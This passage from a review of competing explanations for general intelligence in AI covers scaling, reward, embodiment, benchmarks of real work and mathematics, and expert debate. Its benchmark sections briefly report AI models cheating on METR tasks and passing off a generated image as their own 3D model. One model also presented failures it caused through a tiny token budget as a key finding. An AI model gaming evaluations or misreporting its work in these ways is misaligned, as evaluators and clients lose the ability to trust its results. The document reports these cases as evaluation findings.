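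This makes specific abilities hard to forecast. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reviewed existing data and found that task performance closely followed a linear scaling law in only 39% of cases. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites more encouraging evidence that models with equal loss have equal abilities if they trained on the same data, even if nobody knows beforehand what those abilities will be. This can't be true of every ability in every copy, given the differences between otherwise identical small networks, but it could be true of broad averages.

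There may also be fewer separate abilities to explain than the lists of jumps suggest. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a study of four model families on 22 tasks. Without worked examples in their input, the models did only slightly better than guessing on all but two tasks, one that depended on memory and one that depended on grammar. If most of the jumps depend on learning from such examples (in-context learning), scale may have improved one broad ability rather than dozens of unrelated ones.

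### Flat loss and rising ability

In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, reported the average loss (also called log-perplexity) of the company's base models, which are models before any training by reward. On OpenAI's internal code, the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics, one after another. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the right token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

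Pachocki argues that prediction is the main source of new abilities and that later training draws them out. He expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 but says he doesn't know what they will be, which makes the forecast difficult to refute. The evidence for the link to mathematics also comes from only one upgrade, which may have improved other parts of the model too.

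The same data contain evidence against the simple form of the hypothesis. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. In that time, OpenAI's models went from failing nearly all of the first ARC puzzles to solving most of them. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from training after pretraining and from reasoning at length. OpenAI acknowledges that reasoning at length doesn't lower the loss, even though it greatly increases what a model can do.

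The flat stretch may be partly an artefact. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, after GPT-4, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the figures don't allow for this. If the new tokenizer produced 10% fewer tokens for the same text, a model that predicted the text equally well would have an 11% higher loss per token, which could hide real progress. Measuring loss per byte of text would solve this problem.

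A fairer version of the hypothesis is that prediction creates abilities and reward then makes them reliable, as the experiments with many attempts per problem suggested. Microsoft has made this easier to test by reporting that its MAI-2 Base model has a loss of 0.819 on OpenAI's own test set, with the same tokenizer, which is close to the loss of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. If loss determines what later training can bring out, the same later training should give both models similar abilities. A large difference in abilities would mean that loss doesn't measure something important.

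### Reward and experience as the source

Supporters of scale often cite *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. Sutton argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use growing computing power had outperformed methods that build in human knowledge. In chess and Go, researchers' insights about the game helped at first, but large-scale search and learning eventually worked better. Speech recognition and computer vision followed a similar course.

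Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" is about which methods work best as computers get cheaper. It doesn't show that built-in knowledge is useless to a learner with little data, and Sutton conceded that such knowledge helps in the short term. He also doesn't regard language models as the obvious next example of this pattern. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he objected that they imitate what people have written and have no goals or experience of their own.

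In *Reward is Enough* (2021), Sutton, David Silver, Satinder Singh and Doina Precup argued that maximising reward in a rich enough environment is sufficient to produce all the abilities associated with intelligence. A squirrel that maximises the food it eats has to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and cope with rival squirrels. In their view, each of these abilities would develop because it serves that single goal.

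The phrase "rich enough" makes this argument hard to test. If an agent fails to develop language, a defender can always say that its environment didn't require it, and the hypothesis sets no limit on how long learning may take. AlphaZero, the best-known success, learned chess, shogi and Go from rewards in games against itself, without human examples. It shows that reward can produce superhuman skill, but it is little evidence that reward can produce broad ability, because its developers trained a separate network for each game and supplied the rules and a search procedure.

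In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton argue that AI systems have used up much of the best human data and will have to learn from the results of their own actions. Their example is AlphaProof, a theorem-proving system that began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated about 100 million more through reinforcement learning. However, AlphaProof started from a pretrained language model. Testing whether prediction was necessary would require an agent that reaches similar breadth from reward alone, but the best-known systems trained that way are specialists in games.

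### Can an ordinary network recombine concepts?

The most influential argument for built-in structure is based on people's ability to recombine the parts of a thought. In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn pointed out that anyone who understands "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". A system that builds thoughts from symbols, like the ones Newell and Simon described, has this ability automatically, because both sentences use the same parts and the same rule. A neural network might learn one sentence without the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that networks either fail to explain human thought or succeed only by implementing a symbol system.

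In 2018, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested whether neural networks could combine familiar words in new ways. They used SCAN, a set of about 20,000 simple commands and the matching actions. "Walk twice", for example, means WALK WALK. Networks of the time got over 99% right when the test commands were a random sample. Lake and Baroni then trained them on many commands that used other verbs, but included "jump" only as a command by itself. A person who knows "jump" and "walk twice" can immediately carry out "jump twice", but the networks got only about 1% of such commands right. They also did badly when the test required longer sequences of actions than any in training.

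These networks evidently lacked the ability Fodor and Pylyshyn described. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), Lake and Baroni examined whether the cause was the networks' design or their training. They used a standard transformer but changed its training to many thousands of exercises, each with invented words that followed a new set of rules. In each exercise, the network saw a few examples and had to apply the rules to new combinations.

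On a test with made-up words and coloured circles, people gave the systematic answer about 81% of the time and the network about 82%. The network also made some of the same kinds of mistakes as people, such as translating each word separately in order. With similar practice, it got fewer than 1% of SCAN's "jump" commands wrong.

This result refutes the claim that recombination needs symbolic machinery built into the network. A defender of built-in structure can reply that the researchers put the structure in the exercises instead, since they wrote thousands of small languages that all reward recombination. Ordinary text may contain similar but less concentrated practice. The network also failed on sequences longer than those it had practised, so it had not learned a rule that works at any length.

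Baherwani and colleagues' artificial tasks show how much the right structure can speed up learning. In one task, the network received 16 random bits. Each bit of the answer depended on whether an odd number of three particular input bits were 1, and the network had to learn which three. Without help, its loss alternated between long plateaus and sudden drops. When the researchers biased its attention towards the correct bits, it learned smoothly and almost instantly.

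The saving can grow very quickly with the size of the problem. There are 560 ways to choose three bits from 16, but about 601 million ways to choose 16 bits from 32. When the rule used an intermediate number of the 32 bits, the unaided networks didn't learn the task at all. A structure that is unnecessary in principle can therefore be indispensable with any realistic amount of training. Defenders of built-in structure have a much stronger case if this is what they mean.

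### What infants start with

Elizabeth Spelke and other developmental psychologists argue that people are born with the core knowledge that ARC's puzzles assume. Infants can't describe what they expect, so researchers measure how long they look. In 1985 Renée Baillargeon, Spelke and Stanley Wasserman showed five-month-olds a screen that rotated backwards towards a box behind it. The infants looked longer when the screen seemed to pass through the hidden box than when it stopped at the box, which suggests they expected the box to still be there.

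A five-month-old has already spent hundreds of hours seeing objects, so the early knowledge shown by this result could be innate or learned quickly. Infants can also look longer for reasons other than surprise. Experiments on newly hatched chicks are better evidence for innate structure because researchers can control everything the animals see. Chicks raised with a single object will search for it behind a screen, even though they have had almost no chance to learn about hidden objects in general.

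Researchers can use machine learning to test whether a learner needs such a head start. In 2025 Quentin Garrido and colleagues at Meta tested V-JEPA, a network that learns by predicting hidden parts of ordinary videos. Using a method adapted from infant research, they showed it pairs of clips, one physically possible and one impossible, and checked which it predicted worse. On one benchmark it predicted the impossible clip worse about 98% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. An untrained network of the same design scored close to chance, and a version trained on about a week of distinct video did better than chance.

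V-JEPA learned that objects persist, although nobody had built in the concept of an object. That is strong evidence against the claim that this core knowledge has to be innate in every learner. Evolution may still have supplied it to chicks, which have to follow their mother within hours of hatching and can't take a week to learn it. V-JEPA was much weaker on other principles, including those about collisions.

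### Learning from a child's share of words

The language model Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or roughly a trillion words. A child who heard 10 million words a year would need about 100,000 years to hear that many.

The gap shows that current training uses data less efficiently than children do, but several differences between children and models could explain it. Children may have innate knowledge of language, they see what people are talking about, and they can ask questions. To isolate the effect of one of these advantages, an experiment has to give it to a model and withhold the others.

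For *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (2024), Wai Keen Vong, Lake and colleagues trained a general-purpose network on 61 hours of video from a camera worn on one child's head. The video was recorded between the ages of 6 and 25 months and covers about 1% of the child's waking time. The network had no built-in knowledge of words or objects, and was trained to match frames with what adults were saying at the time. In a test of matching a word to one of four pictures, it was right about 62% of the time, against 25% for guessing. It could also recognise some objects in pictures unlike any in the videos.

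Simple association was therefore enough to learn some everyday nouns from a child's experience. The network's task was easier than the child's in one respect, because it received transcribed words, while a child has to find the words in a stream of sound. The network had no body, but it benefited from the actions of the child who supplied the video, who turned towards interesting things and picked them up.

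In the BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition, researchers test how much language a model can learn from 100 million words, or 10 million in the harder track. The best entries do well at choosing the grammatical sentence from a pair, and on parts of the 2023 evaluation some outperformed models trained on trillions of words. A model without an innate grammar can therefore learn much of English grammar from the amount of language a child receives.

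In the 2024 competition, performance increased strongly with the amount of computing, and the winning model combined predicting the next word with filling in missing words. Successful entries had often gone through the same text many times, which a child can't do, and the 2025 rules capped training at ten passes. No entry in the 2024 track for text and images beat the organisers' baselines, so if seeing the world makes language easier to learn, no entrant had found out how to get that benefit. The challenge tests language more than reasoning or knowledge, so good results from training on 100 million words don't show that general intelligence is possible from that much text.

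### Symbol grounding and the octopus

Stevan Harnad's 1990 paper "The Symbol Grounding Problem" makes the classic argument that text alone cannot be enough. Someone who tries to learn Chinese from only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary will find that every definition leads to more meaningless symbols. Harnad argued that some symbols have to connect to the world through perception before the others can mean anything.

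Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the point to language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). In their thought experiment, two people, A and B, live on separate islands and exchange messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which messages tend to follow which, then cuts off B and replies in B's place. The octopus can manage small talk. But when a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks for help, the octopus can't give useful advice because it has never connected the words to bears or sticks.

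Part of this argument is about the word "meaning", which Bender and Koller define as a relation between language and something outside it. If only that relation counts as understanding, good advice from a text-trained system could not refute them. The other part is a prediction that the octopus will fail in new situations, and language models have weakened it. They can give sensible advice about bears because their training text contains so much of it, whereas the octopus had heard only two people chatting.

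Wei and colleagues describe a more careful test, in which a model had to map words such as compass directions onto positions in a small world laid out as text. Only the largest GPT-3 did better than chance. This result is some evidence that a text-trained network can attach words to new referents after a few examples, although the referents here were also text.

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts*, Qihui Xu and colleagues (2025) measured what language leaves out by comparing how people and models from OpenAI and Google rated 4,442 words. The scales included how pleasant a thing is, how strongly people experience it through each sense, and how much it involves the hands, feet and other parts of the body. The models' ratings matched people's most closely on scales unrelated to the senses, less closely on sensory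 scales and least closely on movement. For instance, a flower is easy to describe as pleasant, but text conveys less about how it feels to hold one.

The embodiment hypothesis predicts this pattern. However, models also trained on images agreed better with people on visual features, even though they had no bodies. This suggests that the text-only models lacked a type of data, not the experience of acting. People born blind also know a great deal about colour and light, which they can only have learned through language and inference. They show that general intelligence doesn't require vision, but because they have bodies, they can't show that it doesn't require action.

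### Watching and acting

In 1963, Richard Held and Alan Hein separated the effects of moving from those of seeing in kittens. Pairs of kittens shared a carousel, where one walked and pulled the other in a small carriage, so that both saw much the same things. The active kittens learned to put out a paw before touching a surface and to avoid an apparent drop, but the passive ones did not. After about two days of moving freely in the light, the passive kittens behaved normally. The kittens seemed to need active movement to learn to guide themselves by sight, but only a small amount.

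LeCun's research programme assumes that a similar division of labour will work. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposed that a system should learn a world model mostly by watching, then use it to plan. He argues that text carries too little information. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and at two million bytes a second the eyes have sent the brain about 10^14 bytes, several times the text used to train a large language model. But much of that visual data is redundant because one moment looks almost exactly like the next, so the byte count greatly overstates how much there is to learn.

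LeCun's networks, including V-JEPA, predict an abstract summary of the next scene, which can leave out unpredictable details. When wind blows through a tree, for example, nobody can predict how each leaf will move, and a network trained to predict every pixel wastes computation on it. LeCun has since founded a company, Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, to pursue this approach.

V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in 2025, is the most direct test of it so far. Meta trained the network on over a million hours of internet video, and then on 62 hours of recordings of robot arms so that it could predict the effects of actions. To carry out a task, it compares the predicted results of many possible movements with a picture of the goal and makes the movement whose predicted result is closest. In laboratories that weren't in its training data, it picked up a cup and put it in the right place in about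 80% of trials, and did the same with a box in about 65%.

These are simple tasks for a toddler, and the arm could plan only a short way ahead without intermediate goals. On IntPhys 2, Meta's harder test of intuitive physics, people were nearly perfect, while current models, including those trained mainly on video, were close to chance. The grasp of simple scenes behind the earlier 98% score therefore didn't extend to complicated ones.

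What a model learns from text can also help it control a robot. Google DeepMind's RT-2 (2023) is a model trained on text and images from the web, then trained further to output robot movements. In situations missing from its robot data, it succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 32% for an earlier system without the web training. This training should not have helped a robot arm choose the right object if concepts from text were symbols with no connection to the world.

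Robots therefore seem to need some data about the effects of their own actions, but far less if they have already learned from recordings of people's actions. A fair test of the embodiment hypothesis would use questions about physical situations that nobody has described or filmed, such as whether a newly designed tool will slip in a wet hand. Researchers could train two copies of a network on the same recordings and let only one control a robot. If the other copy answered the questions as well after a further million hours of video, a body would reduce the data needed but would not be necessary.

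## What AI systems do in real work and research

The experiments so far usually used short tasks with complete instructions and answers that someone could score. Paid work is rarely like this. For example, a client might send a picture of a ring, ask for the same ring with a different stone, and expect the designer to know what a finished design looks like. The job was not designed to measure intelligence. It may also take days, so an early mistake can spoil the work that follows.

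Reports of ordinary use are hard to interpret because people help the system and tend to publicise successes. The most informative studies take tasks from real work or research and control the conditions.

### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, summarises how long a task a model can handle by its 50% time horizon. This is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. It doesn't measure how long the model runs, as eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out. Testers time people on each task, let the model try the same tasks, and fit a curve of roughly this form:

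P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person takes to do the task, h is the horizon, and b is how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If h is 12 hours and b is 1, the model completes half of the 12-hour tasks and 20% of the 48-hour tasks, and it still fails 20% of the 3-hour tasks.

This method no longer gives a usable number for the strongest models of 2026. METR (2026) got three very different results for GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated.

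| Cheating attempts | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's standard) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

The upper end of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. Cheating is part of the problem, but METR also has few long tasks. Only five of its 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder. One extra success changes the success rate on those tasks by 20 percentage points. Claude Mythos Preview already had a horizon of at least 16 hours.

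The method also assumes that tasks which take people longer are harder for models. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* accepts this for fields such as coding, but finds that it fails for freelance work in general, where models did as well on long projects as on short ones, or slightly better. This makes b zero or negative in the formula, so h has no useful meaning. In minutes, models finished some digital art and coding that would take a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, which a skilled person does quickly.

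### Freelance projects and office tasks

The freelance results come from the Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety built with Scale Labs. It contains 240 projects from 358 freelancers, in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Each project includes the client's brief, the input files and the work a professional delivered, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. The projects took people 28.9 hours on average, with a median of 11.5. Human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI system's work as at least as good as the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

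The best system passed 2.5% of projects when the index came out. Opus 4.6 later reached 4.2%, and the latest published scores are 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 passed 38 projects and Opus 4.8 passed 20, a gap that is unlikely to be chance, but Opus 4.8 passed only five more than GPT-5.5.

Better models explain only part of the rise. The three newest systems also had a desktop with over 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised each draft as a demanding client would. The Center for AI Safety found that this agent improved the results. Fable 5 also had $150 to spend per project, compared with $50 for the others.

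When the center tried using an AI judge in place of its human judges, GPT-5.5 scored 17.9% instead of 6.3%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had delivered an attractive picture from an image generator instead of a view of its own crude 3D model. A judge could catch this only by inspecting the 3D file. The AI judge's error matters for any self-reported figure based on automatic grading, because an AI judge may share the weaknesses of the system it grades.

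Even these projects exclude physical work and direct contact with clients. Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in such benchmarks are too self-contained for a high score to imply that AI could do all the work of a profession.

Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's regular work, including graphic design and planning research, and judged the results by the standards it uses for employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. The models were better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that needed judgment. In a pilot experiment, Astra set the token budget so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

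In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including newer versions of both leaders, and none met the employee standard. However, the tasks were not a neutral sample. Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task from the earlier evaluation because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. If evaluators remove every task a model masters, models will always seem to fail at the remaining tasks.

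### Open problems in mathematics

Models have gone much further in mathematics than in office work. An OpenAI model resolved the unit distance conjecture, posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* counts this among the significant contributions AI systems have made autonomously. An open problem is an unusually clean test of the stored-skill hypothesis because there is no published solution for a model to memorise.

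Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a benchmark that measures how often AI models solve open mathematical problems, which a single famous success can't show. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose 68 of the 652 still unsolved. He included only problems whose solution, if found by a person, would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Each model had one attempt at each problem, with $300 of computing, up to 72 hours and no internet access. It had to write its proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

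GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other four models solved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts with larger budgets, and its total rose to five. Astra solved one problem in all six attempts and another in all four, but it solved none of 63 other problems in 172 attempts. If its average chance of success on those attempts had been 2%, it would have failed all of them only about 3% of the time. So even within mathematics, Astra's success depends heavily on the problem.

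The failures are weak evidence against general intelligence, because human mathematicians had also failed to solve these problems. Some may also be due to the need to use Lean. The proof of the unit distance result took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical writing but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because it relied on a deep theorem that nobody had yet added to Lean's library.

OpenAI's own announcements describe many more results but give less information about failures. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that OpenAI's system generated the arguments, while people helped to write the manuscripts and formalise the proofs. Willison (2026) notes that OpenAI claims to have spent less than $2,000 on each solution but doesn't say how many other problems it spent $2,000 on without solving them. Ten solutions would mean a success rate of 50% if the system attempted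 20 problems, but 0.5% if it attempted 2,000.

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by a model that is not publicly available (OpenAI, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). Many have Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors, according to TNW. A Lean proof is strong evidence that the exact statement typed into Lean is true. But as the newsletter writer mvidmar explains, it can't show that this statement is the problem mathematicians cared about, or that the argument is original.

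Inventing an argument is more impressive than reusing a published one, so it matters whether the models' proofs are original. The mathematician Steven Miller says that one of the ten earlier proofs, on sphere packing, takes an argument from his 2016 paper without citing it, and another mathematician has made a similar complaint about a result in group theory. Mowshowitz mentions a later OpenAI paper that may build new theory, but people also dispute what it should have cited. If the complaints are right, the models still had to find the relevant argument and recognize that it applied, so they weren't recalling a finished solution, though they may have drawn on a large store of known techniques.

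### Agents that do research

Most research requires someone to decide what would count as an answer, whereas in mathematics the problem is already stated and a computer can check the proof. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on this less defined kind of work with what they call shadow evaluations. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, with one question per agent. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a table of data no longer resembles what a model was trained on. The agents had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional money for computing. The original authors then graded the agents' papers.

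The agents ran hundreds of experiments, repaired faults in their rented computers and wrote two complete papers. Nine of the 11 collaborators who had made a prediction about this expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

Both agents started with sensible hypotheses, close to those the authors had started with, then dropped them after small and weak tests. The agent working on the personas question had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Each agent spent less than half its budget for model use. Over as many as 15 rounds of revision, AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human experts, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both papers also ran onto a tenth page, over the conference limit of nine.

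Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also had to fix a software fault, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. A repeat of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced nearly all the same failures, so the failures were not specific to one model. The study had no human control. The original researchers had worked on their questions for months, and a good researcher given six days might also have produced a paper that deserved rejection, but would probably not have stopped with most of the budget unspent.

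Anthropic's own assessment of a newer model, Mythos 5.2, describes a similar weakness in biology. According to passages Mowshowitz quotes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the model was highly capable at reviewing literature and at computation, but poor at judging whether an idea was new.

### How the hypotheses explain the uneven profile

A person who can solve a problem that Erdős couldn't can almost certainly also keep a paper to nine pages and notice that a token budget is too small. For an AI system, solving such a problem is much weaker evidence that it can do these simpler tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests everyday computer use. The two percentages aren't on the same scale, so the 25-point gap between them has no exact meaning.

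Comparing models with one another avoids part of that problem. Lee divides Epoch AI's capability index by field in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra scores 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 leads with 167. That six-point gap between Astra's two scores is larger than its four-point overall lead over GPT-5.6 Sol. On another benchmark, which covers 11 professional fields from chip design to law, the best model scored only 12% at launch (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, *GDPx*, 2026). When Kan, Megalaa and colleagues tested newer models in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering.

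The separate-abilities hypothesis predicts profiles like these. A common-capacity account can accommodate them if the system has the capacity but lacks something it needs to apply it, such as a sense, a memory or relevant training. Researchers can test this explanation by supplying the missing part. Kirgis and colleagues let their agents keep a research log and gave them detailed criticism, yet the agents still drifted from their instructions and didn't rethink their methods. A lack of notes or feedback therefore doesn't seem to explain these failures.

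Training is harder to rule out as an explanation. A developer can reward a model automatically when a proof passes Lean or a program passes its tests, but nobody has an equally reliable check for a good research question. The models are mostly stronger on tasks that can be checked reliably. This explanation weakens the common-capacity hypothesis, because the more each kind of judgment needs its own training, the less a common capacity explains about the models' performance.

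The stored-skill hypothesis fits the failures of judgment, since finished papers rarely record which approaches the researchers abandoned and why. It fits the Erdős problems less well. The embodiment hypothesis explains little of this unevenness, because nearly all these tasks take place on a computer, and it predicts weakness at physical work. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* quotes Anthropic as saying that Fable 5.2 controls robots much better than its predecessors, even on tasks it was never explicitly trained to do. This is the company's own claim, and it leaves open how much other robot data the model had seen.

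Results pooled across a company can make AI look more evenly capable than any single model is. If one OpenAI model proves theorems and another operates a browser, the company has both skills, but this doesn't show whether one system can combine them. METR estimated that AI speeds up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, but that estimate covers people and their tools working together. According to Mowshowitz, it also refers to a different internal model from the one Anthropic released as Mythos 5.2. Astra is better evidence about a single system, because the same model solved Erdős problems and made the mistake with the token budget.

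### Whether the gaps close together

The hypotheses differ more clearly in what they predict will happen as models improve. If one capacity limits performance on every task, improving it should narrow many gaps at once. If abilities are separate, a gap should close when a developer works on it and otherwise stay open.

Counting the jobs that AI takes over can't show whether its abilities improve together or separately. Suppose that a model meets 95%, 80% and 50% of the requirements of three tasks, and each new version adds five points to all three. The first task reaches 100% after one version, the second after four and the third after ten. AI would master the tasks one by one, even though its performance on all three improved at the same rate. Researchers therefore have to compare how much performance on each task improves.

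*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) examined AI performance on more than 6,000 tasks drawn from the US government's database of occupations, using over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers. Performance mostly improved gradually and broadly, with little sign of abrupt jumps in narrow sets of tasks. This is the pattern we would expect if a common capacity were growing. But the study included only text tasks that a language model could plausibly do, which leaves out many of the widest gaps in AI performance. Broad gains could also come from developers working on many kinds of task at once, as with benchmark scores.

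Assessments of individual models are less uniform. One user, Mowshowitz, judged GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent than its predecessor but less useful in many ways. Ethan Mollick, a business-school professor who tried Fable 5.2 before its release, calls it "almost" AGI, in the limited sense of matching most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. He writes in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that its weaknesses are no longer simple errors or invented facts. If he is right, one large class of failures has shrunk across many fields while others remain. His evidence is a series of impressive demonstrations without a comparison group.

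A sharper test would track the effects of a single change. If a developer improved only a model's long-term memory, for instance, outsiders could check which performance gaps narrowed. Improvement only on tasks that depend on remembering would support the view that the abilities are separate. If the model also got better at graphic design and experimental judgment, that would suggest that a common limit had held these abilities back.

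### Learning on the job

New employees are also uneven, but they improve with correction. On Chollet's learning-efficiency view, tests of intelligence should measure this improvement, which the studies above barely do. The attempts at Erdős problems lasted at most three days in the benchmark run, a freelance project at most one day, and the research runs six days. In the research runs, repeated criticism over several days never brought either paper up to the standard of the agent's own reviewer.

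Epoch AI's regular tasks would suit a longer experiment. One copy of a model could do a month of tasks in order, keeping its notes and its colleagues' corrections, while a second copy did the same tasks but started afresh each time. If both scored 65% at the start, and the first ended the month at 80% and the second at 67%, experience would account for 13 points of the first copy's gain, and the other two points would come from easier tasks or chance. Comparing the first copy with a new hire doing the same work would show whether 13 points is a lot. If models with equal scores in the first week differed widely by the fourth, that would support Chollet's claim that existing skill is a poor guide to the ability to learn.

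## Expert opinion, public claims and past predictions

Expert opinion mostly summarises evidence that other people can check. It is more useful when experts know results that outsiders don't, or when they predict an outcome before anyone knows it.

### What AI researchers said in 2025

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, asked researchers how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to yield AGI. The Decoder reports that 76% doubted it would. Fortune (2025) presented the result as support for LeCun's earlier claim that scaling up language models alone would not lead to human-level AI.

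The question was broader than LeCun's claim because it covered every current approach, and respondents had to decide what "current" meant. Some may have counted training by reward as part of scaling, and others as the kind of new idea that scaling lacked, so two people who expected the same future could have given opposite answers.

The survey had 475 respondents, of whom 67% worked mainly in academia, 19% worked in corporate research and about a fifth were students, according to AAAI (2025). Respondents could choose which topics to answer questions on. Just over 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% answered those on embodied AI, so the 76% figure may also describe only part of the sample. People who choose a topic probably have stronger views on it than those who skip it.

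Many of those who answered the reasoning questions leaned towards something like built-in structure, with 61.8% saying that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic. 75% agreed that embodiment was important for the future of AI research, but this is a much weaker claim than that intelligence requires a body.

These answers predate the models that solved Erdős problems and ARC's games. Repeating the question would show how much those results changed researchers' minds. Surveys about when AGI will arrive can't show this, because people can give the same date for different reasons. Two people may both expect it in 2040, one because they think new mechanisms will take that long to invent and the other because they think enough computing power will take that long to build.

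### The argument that AGI already exists

In the *Nature* comment *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that language models are already generally intelligent. The four researchers work in philosophy, computer science, linguistics and data science. They start from a common informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They don't require a machine to do all of these tasks, since no individual can, and they don't require perfection or a human-like design.

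Chen and colleagues judge models by their behaviour, as people judge one another, and gather evidence from many tests. Johnson, in a summary for the University of California, describes their three tiers of evidence. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second includes gold-medal performance in olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent practical and creative reasoning. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few people achieve. Chen and colleagues say the leading models have reached the first two.

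They also answer a series of objections, several of which Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes:

- **Models have no body.** People would call an alien intelligent if it communicated only by radio.
- **Models have no goals of their own.** An oracle that spoke only when questioned could still be intelligent.
- **Models invent facts.** People have false memories and assert them confidently.
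- **Models lack a world model.** Having one requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances differed.
- **Models need far more data than children.** A chess master who took ten years to reach a given level plays as well as one who took a year.

The answer about chess contradicts the learning-efficiency view. The two masters are equally good at chess, but most people would expect the faster learner to pick up Go sooner, and Chollet's definition is about that difference. The answer about world models sets an easy standard, but capable systems can still fail to meet it. The taxi network trained on shortest routes gave nearly perfect directions until it had to handle detours.

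### Replies to the comment

The philosopher Daniel Story objected on Daily Nous that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, then call it bias when critics mention human abilities that involve a body. He has a point. Chen and colleagues could avoid the inconsistency by limiting their claim to tasks that people can do through text and images, but that claim would be narrower than their definition.

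The philosopher Tim Maudlin argued that behaviour can't define intelligence, because a large enough look-up table could pass any typed test without being intelligent. This seems right about definitions, but no actual model could be such a table, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^400 possible sequences of 100 words, and the visible universe has only about 10^80 atoms. A model that answers new questions well must therefore be computing many of its answers, though possibly by shortcuts.

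Maudlin's other argument is harder to answer. He says that what we know about a system's origins should affect what we infer from its behaviour. Mitchell's doubts about machines that pass the bar exam rest on the same point. Chen and colleagues want to apply the same standard to people and machines, but under a fair standard the same behaviour can still be stronger evidence of intelligence in one than in the other.

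In *AI and the human mind*, a reply in Nature, Vannacci (2026) argues that predicting tokens statistically is enough to explain what models do, so there is no need to infer understanding. To establish AGI, he would want evidence that a system's known mechanism can't fully account for its behaviour. No machine that works by physical causes could provide such evidence. Prediction is also too general an explanation, since both taxi networks learned by prediction but only one acquired a usable map.

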